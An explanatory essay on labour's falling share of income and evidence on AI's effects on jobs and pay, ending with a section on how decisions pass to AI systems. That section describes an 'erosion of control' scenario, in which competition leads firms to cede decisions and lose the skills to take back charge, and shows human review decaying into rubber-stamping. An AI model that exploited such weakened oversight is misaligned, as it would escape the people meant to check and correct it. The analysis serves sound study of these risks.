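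Labour's share of income falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity. This can happen when machines take over tasks, but also when firms raise prices faster than wages, so the cause can't be inferred from the fall alone.

### How much of the fall is real

Part of the measured fall comes from how statisticians define pay. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a wage for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, but no record shows the split, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, notes that such assumptions can change both the level and the trend of the labour share. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the published decline up to that time to the Bureau's treatment of the self-employed.

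Economists can avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, which record wages and profits separately. But the owners of a corporation can choose whether to pay themselves in wages or profits. Before 1986, doctors who owned their practice had good reason to take its earnings as salaries, because the corporation would otherwise pay tax on them as profit. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made it cheaper to organise as a "pass-through", a business whose profits are taxed only as the personal income of its owners. Many owners switched and took more of their earnings as profit instead of salary.

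In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) reassigned business activity to the legal form it would have taken before the reform. This removed a third of the decline in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. The measured share fell from 62.9% to 57.9%, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, so about 1.6 of the five percentage points came from changes in businesses' legal form.

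Depreciation also lowers the measured share. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 replacing worn-out machines, leaving $30 for its owners. It then moves to computers that wear out sooner, produces $109 and spends $19 on replacements. Wages and owners' income are unchanged, but the labour share falls from 60% to 55% because the usual measure counts replacement spending as part of output. AI chips become obsolete quickly, so this distortion is probably growing.

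The treatment of software could matter even more. Until 1999, US statisticians treated a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. They now treat it as investment, and since 2013 have treated research and development the same way. These changes add to measured output, and the national accounts assign all of the added income to capital. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that the changes account for the entire long-run decline in labour's share. Software is a real asset and its owners earn money from it, so this does not make the decline an illusion, but the size of the fall depends on an accounting convention about who earns the income from ideas.

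Stock pay works in a similar way. The Bureau counts it when employees gain full ownership of their shares or exercise their options, not when the company grants them. *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a note in which Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala combined this effect with those of pass-throughs and depreciation. Duggirala estimates that labour's share has fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the 1990s, and he attributes about 40% of the fall, or three points, to measurement. He considers the other 4.5 points real and attributes them mostly to higher markups, automation and workers' weaker bargaining power. Barr also said that the downward trend remains after such adjustments.

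ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, objects that labour's lost share has not simply gone to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, dividends and interest paid by private firms grew by 52%, while the income of households and government grew by 72%. Companies kept most of the growth in profits to reinvest. This is a good reason not to assume that investors have received the lost share as cash. But retained profits still belong to shareholders, who can sell their shares for more, so the objection is more about when owners receive the money than who receives it.

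### Other countries

If technology caused the fall, labour's share should also have fallen in other rich countries, which bought the same computers and robots. Studies differ on whether it did, depending on their method. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) covered 59 countries and found that the corporate labour share had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since 1975, with declines in most countries and most industries. The abstract of Karabarbounis's later update, reproduced in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026), describes a continuing decline in the United States and elsewhere, with the US share in 2022 at its lowest since the Great Depression.

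In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton question whether the fall is global. In many countries the corporate figures include housing, and the treatment of the self-employed varies. After correcting for both, they found that labour's share fell clearly in the United States but was broadly stable in most other advanced economies. The International Labour Organization's worldwide estimate, which covers poor countries and the self-employed, fell by only 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, to 52.4%.

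The American fall is therefore unusually large. Technology alone can't easily explain that, though the same technology might have had different effects in countries with stronger unions or stricter competition policy.

### Cheaper machines and automation

The rival explanations for the fall have different implications for how much the economy needs workers. If machines have taken over tasks, production depends less on workers, but if firms have gained the power to charge customers more or pay workers less, production may depend on workers as much as ever.

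Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute the fall to cheaper capital. Equipment, especially computers, became much less expensive relative to other goods, so firms bought more of it and used less labour. They compared countries and found that the labour share had fallen further where the price of investment goods had fallen further. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, and calculated that cheaper investment goods explain roughly half of the global decline. The explanation works only if that elasticity is above 1, and most other estimates are below 1.

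Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model avoids this difficulty because it allows machines to lower the labour share by taking over tasks, whatever the elasticity. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they used US industry data to estimate how fast this has happened. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the difference adds up to about a tenth of labour demand, enough to account for much of the fall in the labour share.

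Nobody observes the tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation from the part of the fall in each industry's labour share that prices and wages do not explain. This weakens the calculation, because an industry in which a few firms gained the power to raise their prices would look, in these data, like one that had automated.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared changes in jobs and pay between 1990 and 2007 across 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. They calculated each zone's exposure from the industries it had before robots spread and the number of robots those industries later installed. Because a local slump or boom could affect both robot installations and jobs, they predicted American installations from installations in the same industries in five European countries.

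One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. Gains elsewhere offset some of that loss, since cheaper cars benefit buyers across the country. After allowing for trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the same increase lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The local figures come fairly directly from the data, but the national ones also depend on a model of how zones trade.

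These effects are real but small. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national estimates are roughly the total effect of the robots installed in those years. Lower wages and fewer jobs together cut the country's wage bill by about 0.75%. If output had stayed the same, that would have taken less than half a percentage point off the labour share. Robots also raise output, which would lower the share further, but robots cannot account for most of the fall.

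*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) examined 17 countries over nearly the same period and found faster productivity growth with no significant loss of total employment. Robots are only one kind of automation. Software has probably replaced more tasks, but it is much harder to count.

### Imports, dominant firms and weaker unions

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin favour trade as an explanation. When a US company moves the labour-intensive part of its production abroad, the production that remains has a lower labour share. The industries facing the largest increases in import competition had the largest falls in the share of income going to payroll. They estimate that imports could explain 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall over 25 years. Comparing industries cannot easily separate the effects of trade from those of automation, since manufacturers exposed to Chinese competition also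 had the strongest reasons to automate. Trade is also a poor explanation for the fall since the pandemic.

Another explanation is that customers have moved to very productive companies, which tend to have low labour shares because they sell so much per worker. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020), uses US census records on firms in six large sectors from 1982 to 2012. The overall labour share fell as sales shifted to very productive companies, even though the typical firm's share changed little. The fall was largest in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

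In *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021), Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that labour's share of income in US manufacturing fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the share in the typical plant rose by more than three percentage points. This pattern would be unlikely if every factory were gradually replacing its workers, but it could have arisen if a few heavily automated plants took business from the rest.

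Dominant firms may also charge a higher markup, which is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup among US listed companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists think the increase was much smaller, because the estimate leaves out costs such as marketing and management, which have grown.

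Markups can lower the labour share without any change in how goods are made. A firm that pays $60 in wages to produce something it sells for $100 has a labour share of 60%, ignoring materials. If it gains the power to charge $110, the share drops to about 55%, although it needs as many workers as before. The labour share is therefore a weaker measure of how much production depends on people. With a markup of 15% and a labour share of 52.7%, output would fall by about 0.61% if one worker in a hundred stopped working, which is about the same as in a competitive economy with a labour share of 60%.

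Weaker unions have a similar effect, because firms keep money that workers used to win in negotiations. About a third of American workers in private companies belonged to a union in the 1950s, and about 6% do now. *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, 2020) estimates how much extra workers earn, compared with what they could get elsewhere, by sharing in their employer's profits. In corporations outside finance, this extra pay fell from 12% of net output in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain most or all of the fall in those companies' labour share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found only weak support for the idea, because industries that lost more union members did not have clearly larger falls in the labour share.

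Added together, these estimates account for several times the actual fall in labour's share. They cover different periods and sectors, and the causes overlap. A company can automate, win customers from its rivals and then charge more, and researchers studying any one of these changes would attribute the result to that change. The evidence from individual firms and plants makes it unlikely that the main cause is automation spread evenly across the economy, but it does not show how much of dominant firms' success is due to automation.

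### The fall since the pandemic, and the part AI can have played

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, June 2026), by four economists and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, breaks down the most recent fall. The share had dropped 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. One possible reason was that the economy had shifted towards industries that use little labour. If output moves from hospitals to oil wells, for example, the national labour share falls even if the share within each industry stays the same.

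They divided the economy into 14 sectors and separated the change in the payroll share, which excludes benefits, into changes within each sector and shifts of output between sectors. The fall between 2019 and 2024 came entirely from changes within sectors, as did the falls from 1999 to 2004 and from 2007 to 2012. They concluded that the recent decline resembles earlier ones and that there is little evidence it will develop differently.

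This rules out the simple explanation that technology companies grew and pulled the average down. It does not distinguish the effects of automation from those of market power, because a shift of sales from small retailers to a giant one happens within a single sector. The breakdown also stops in 2024. The share has fallen quickly since then, and Barr called the decline over the past year particularly steep. Liberty Street Economics described the share as flattening out after a recovery, as it did before 2000, but the share was about a percentage point lower in the next two quarters.

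S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor to the fall since the pandemic and quotes economists who argue that companies are putting money into data centres, and that higher productivity lets them delay hiring. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, disagrees in Roytburg (2026), *‘I don't think there's a floor’*. He says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, capital spending and companies hiring less after taking on too many people. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a drop in the labour share as the surest sign that firms have adopted AI agents, though the share was falling long before such agents existed.

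AI can explain only part of the fall in labour's share, because most of the drop of about 11 points since 2000 came before the pandemic. The share has fallen about two and a half points since the pandemic began, counting the New York Fed's 1.6 points and the decline since June. Even if AI had caused all of that, it would account for less than a quarter of the fall since 2000. Its actual contribution must be smaller, because few firms used generative AI before 2023, and because inflation and the recovery from the pandemic also affected the share.

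The past year is harder to judge. Profits per unit of output in corporations outside finance rose by 18.7% in the year to September 2026, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could produce this pattern by replacing workers, or by enriching the companies that sell chips and computing capacity without replacing many people. Daco thinks AI has so far brought only greater concentration. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Choosing between these explanations requires evidence on the jobs and pay of people whose work AI can do, which figures on income shares don't provide.

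## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, systems that carry out whole pieces of computer work by themselves, on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly as freelance work. In October 2025 the best agent could finish about one project in forty well enough for a client to accept it. By November 2026 the best agent could finish two in five.

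*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its projects from fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours. An AI agent receives a written brief and the files needed for the work. Three human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

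In 2025, agents often failed in crude ways, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects but would have earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991 (1.2%), because it succeeded mainly on low-paying ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for its new model Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

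A rate of 41% does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and it gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. A client also has to check the work. This may not take long, since the evaluators needed about 11 minutes per project, while the original work took 29 hours on average. Trying the AI first could therefore be worthwhile even if it fails more often than not. But the evaluators had a finished human version to compare it with, which a client who uses only the AI would not have.

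However capable AI is, it affects jobs only when somebody uses it. Freelance markets adjust quickly because a client can decide not to post the next project. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to 2025, reported that demand on these markets for skills that AI replaces easily, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20% to 50%. Companies get most of their work done by employees, whose jobs combine many tasks. In December 2025, only 17% of US businesses, and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026). In a survey of mostly large firms by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% used AI somewhere in the business, but most were still experimenting.

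### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, payroll records should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. The paper's August 2026 revision follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

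The study found no widespread job displacement. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the group of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell, and base pay hardly adjusted.

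The job shortfall is small compared with the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%.

The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task or work on it together with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Where people use AI more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. They suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than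 knowledge from practice, and new graduates have mostly the first kind.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole US labour market by measuring the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the occupational mix of an earlier date. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues there reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. This fits the payroll data, but the measure is not very sensitive. If employers hire fewer junior programmers and keep the senior ones, the share of programmers in the workforce barely changes.

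### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

An exposure rating describes what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a particular employer uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers in Denmark directly. Working with the national statistics office, they surveyed 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support staff. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

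Humlum and Vestergaard compared the change in chatbot users' earnings after ChatGPT's release with the change in similar non-users' earnings over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any steady gap that already existed between the two groups. The estimated effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction by December 2024. The result was the same for daily users. The first version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) had ruled out effects above 1% and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average.

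Work changed even though pay did not. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. At workplaces that did at least one of these things, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks like these restore demand for labour, though we cannot tell from workers' own reports how much labour the tasks require.

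Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark as the American study did, but the decline was no larger at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that did not. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the decline should have been larger at the firms that encouraged their use.

By contrast, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, 2025) found that from early 2023, junior employment at American firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came from slower hiring. The paper used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations.

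Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements identify the firms that use chatbots, because staff can use a chatbot without a specialist to install it. A firm that recruits AI specialists is also unusual in other ways. It may be a technology company that hired too many juniors in 2021, or it may have decided to employ fewer juniors before it advertised. The Danish survey is a better measure of chatbot use, but it covers a small country and ends earlier.

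### Why the results differ

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, technology companies stopped the heavy hiring they had done during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply from 2022, which hurts industries that depend on investors' money. Both changes could have reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations even without AI.

Neither conditions in the technology sector nor interest rates seems enough by itself to explain the gap in the payroll data. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. When they compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, the estimate for young workers in the most exposed group barely changed, from 17.9% to 17.8% below the least exposed group.

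Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the estimates shrink when the comparison allows for that:

| Age | Employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed | The same, allowing for the share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9% | −9.1% |
| 26–30 | −4.8% | −4.5% |
| 31–34 | −1.4% | −1.5% |
| 35–40 | +0.1% | +1.3% |
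| 41–49 | +3.1% | 0.0% |
| 50 and over | −0.9% | −2.9% |

Allowing for education halves the figure for the youngest workers, and its margin of error then just includes zero. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021 rather than 2018, the figure falls from 19.3% to 5.9%. A weak job market for graduates in general would produce this pattern. AI would too if it is best at the work graduates do, and in that case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

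A general freeze in hiring could have a similar result. Graduates usually start work at 22 or later, so the number in work at that age depends heavily on current hiring, while a 40-year-old who already has a job keeps it unless she is dismissed. However, the researchers also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office work held up better. By November 2022 the exposed occupations' relative position was back near its pre-pandemic level, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall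 hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

The Danish comparison can also miss effects of AI, because it only detects those that differ between users and non-users. Suppose one accounting firm uses AI to cut its prices, and a competitor without AI loses clients and stops recruiting. AI has reduced junior employment at the competitor, but the comparison would not count this as an effect of AI. Firms may hire less because they expect to use AI later, and the comparison could miss that too.

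Timing probably explains more of the disagreement than any of this. The Danish data end in December 2024, ten months before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The American payroll data end in June 2026, five months before an agent reached 41.3%. Adoption takes longer still, because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit from a new technology. Barr gives the example of electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity fully because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

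Humlum and Vestergaard's results are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 replaced few people at the firms that used them. AI therefore probably did not cause most of the early decline in junior hiring, at least in Denmark. The growth in the American gap since 2025 is easier to attribute to AI, but nobody has yet published an equally careful comparison for the agents firms use now.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

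Most news about AI and jobs comes from companies' own announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The cuts attributed to AI numbered 20,992 in November and 142,393 since January, the latter 160% more than in the same months of 2025 (the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

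The monthly totals of job cuts that companies attribute to AI vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. Companies blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), and for fewer than 1,400 in October. The totals differ so much because a few large companies announced plans in one month and not in the other.

Many of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and the count does not separate such plans from immediate dismissals. Nobody checks the reasons companies give, either. A company with falling sales, or one that hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, so the count could overstate or understate AI's role.

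AI's share of announced job cuts has grown partly because total cuts have fallen. Companies attributed 54,694 cuts, or 4.7% of the total, to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In 2026 the share was about 21%, but total cuts fell by 41% over the same period. More than half of that drop came from government agencies, which announced far fewer cuts. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been about 12%.

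The job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 also make up less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals, even if all of them have already happened. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Layoff counts miss the change that appears in the payroll data, however, because a company that never advertises a junior job has no layoff to announce.

November's report is harder to dismiss in one respect, because consumer goods makers and insurers were prominent in the cuts blamed on AI. Technology companies used to account for most of those cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said these companies tie AI to long-term plans for how they will do the work. He also pointed out that employers' hiring plans were up 36% on the year.

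### Barr's three scenarios

In his February speech, Barr, a central banker, described a range of possible outcomes. In the gradual scenario, AI spreads somewhat faster than computers or the internet did. Some occupations disappear and others grow, productivity and real wages rise, and unemployment increases only a little while people retrain.

Barr calls the extreme case a "jobless boom". AI agents take over professional and service work, robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport, and layoffs soar. Over time, many people leave the labour force because no employer has a use for them, and society has to find another way to share the gains. In Barr's remaining scenario, AI progress stalls because developers run short of data, electricity or money. AI ends up about as useful as email and search engines, and the risk falls on the investors and lenders who paid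 for data centres rather than on workers.

In February, Barr thought the evidence best fitted the gradual scenario, though he did not rule out the others. His view had changed little by July, when he saw little evidence of displacement across the economy and some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). He expects the disruption to be painful but relatively short. The stall scenario now looks less likely than it did in February, at least as far as capabilities go, because agents have improved so much on the Remote Labor Index, but money or electricity could still run short.

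The latest monthly figures are not enough to tell which scenario the United States is in. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month, yet unemployment was only 4%. A jobless boom would eventually bring high unemployment. Weak job growth without high unemployment can have a simpler cause. Barr said in February that the labour force had almost stopped growing, so the economy needed few new jobs to keep people in work.

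Barr says the Federal Reserve can bring jobs back in an ordinary recession by cutting interest rates, which encourages spending. But lower rates will not restore jobs lost because firms permanently need fewer people, and Barr warns that officials may find it hard to tell the two situations apart as they happen.

### What would show up first

Someone who loses a job to AI and soon finds another at similar pay is still needed. To tell whether labour as a whole is becoming dispensable, economists would have to look at how many people firms hire and what happens to those they let go. Unemployment and labour's share of income would probably change later than these measures. Average wages could mislead, since in Korinek and Suh's model they rise for most of the way to full automation.

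Hiring should weaken first, because leaving a post empty is cheaper and draws less attention than dismissing someone. It has already weakened for young workers in exposed occupations. If AI is the cause and keeps improving, the employment gap should spread to older workers, and to occupations where people now use AI as an assistant and employment is holding up. Among older workers, the group to watch is people aged 26 to 30. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is about 5% lower in relative terms, which could still be chance. Once the gap had spread, firms would begin to dismiss experienced staff, and the rate of departures from exposed jobs would rise instead of falling.

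Less exposed occupations would provide the more important evidence, because if pay fell only in exposed occupations, that would show only that particular skills had lost their value. Employment of young people in less exposed occupations has grown by 10% since 2022, so most of those whom the exposed occupations did not hire have found other work. If there were no longer enough of these other jobs, displaced office workers would crowd into care, building and other work that AI cannot yet do, and real pay there would fall too.

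Some of these signs would appear quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, tracks employment by age and AI exposure in the ADP data. Learning what displaced workers earn in their next job takes longer because researchers have to follow the same people for a year or more. Repeating the Danish study would require new surveys as well as the pay records.

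## How decisions pass to AI and become hard to take back

A company can hand a decision to AI without dismissing anyone, so the change may not show up in employment figures. Delegation means giving a task or decision to an AI system so that no person handles it case by case. It usually happens in stages. The AI first gives advice, then drafts decisions for a person to approve, and approval becomes routine. The staff who could make the decision without the AI leave, or the company never trains replacements. Eventually, stopping the system costs more than the company is willing to pay.

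### Why companies delegate

Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures that push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. One is competition, since a company that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Another is that AI labour is easy to copy. Training an expert takes years, but a company with one working AI agent can run a thousand more for the price of the compute. A third is that regulation and taxes burden human labour more than AI. A US employer, for example, pays 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on software.

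Kulveit and colleagues call the remaining pressure "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a skill, companies stop teaching it and students stop learning it, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary. This can happen even if the expectation is wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals were still short of radiologists nine years later. If they had taken his advice, the shortage would have been worse, and they would have had to rely on AI that was not ready.

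Competition does not always favour delegating decisions to AI. A company gains by removing a human check only if the check costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and a company that removes it too early will lose money and customers. But this incentive to keep the check protects only against mistakes that the company itself pays for.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes under the heading "erosion of control" how competition could lead people to give up power through a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money. In this account, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind. Once AI sets the pace of business, only more AI can keep up, so companies that began by automating emails end up automating whole departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to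 take charge again, and by then switching the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods.

Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a scenario and give no data on how often companies take each step. They compare AI to the power grid. People need the grid, but engineers can still repair it, so the scenario depends more on people losing skills than on their needing the system.

### From advice to delegation

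Anthropic's Economic Index is one of the few measures of delegation. It classifies Claude use as "automation" when users hand over a task and "augmentation" when they work on it with the model. In August 2025, automation made up 77% of the sampled business use, which came through the API that lets a company's own software call the model. In the chat app, the split was about even. By November 2025, augmentation had overtaken automation in the app by 52% to 45% (Anthropic, 2026).

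Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation through the API had "decreased sharply", though API users still gave far more one-way instructions than chat users. The marketing news site PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows. That is plausible, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one job into many small requests, and Anthropic counts each one separately.

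These percentages don't measure how many business decisions AI makes. A request to translate a document counts as automation even if a translator then corrects every line, and a conversation can count as collaboration even if the user accepts whatever the model recommends. The figures also cover only one supplier, so 77% is best read as a sign that full delegation was already common in software that companies build on AI.

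People delegate more when a product makes it easy. In the Index's June report, Anthropic (2026) compared the same kinds of work in chat and in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, a similar product for office tasks, but only a single prompt in Claude Code. Across all types of output, about two thirds of the difference in the AI's autonomy came from people delegating more of the same task. The difference persisted when both products ran on the same model, so better AI cannot be the only reason for it. Product designers could therefore slow delegation by requiring more input from the user.

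Experienced users of AI delegate less in some ways and more in others. In the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a bare instruction. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users of the agent Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they notice the problem.

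Even heavy users of AI said in 2025 that they could fully delegate little of their work. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes Anthropic's survey of 132 of its own engineers and its interviews with 53 people. According to Anthropic, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Agents have improved greatly since then.

### When approval becomes routine

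As AI gets more accurate, catching each of its errors costs more. Suppose a reviewer earns $40 an hour, needs five minutes to check a case and catches every error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she finds about one error in every ten cases, so each one costs the company about $33 to catch. At 99% accuracy the cost is $333, and at 99.9% it is $3,333. A company that considers only its own costs will stop checking once catching an error costs more than a typical error would. This may be sensible for restaurant bookings, but a wrongly refused insurance claim may cost the customer far more than it costs the insurer.

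Reviewers also catch fewer errors than this calculation assumes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed, although their instruments showed everything they needed to know.

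Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 45% correctly. An organisation that loses its experts may therefore lose the people most likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

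At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors' approval seems to have become a formality even with much simpler software. The system flagged claims for tests that did not match the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

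AI agents can produce more than people have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour that its employees worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that reading what their agents write in a week would take an employee 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

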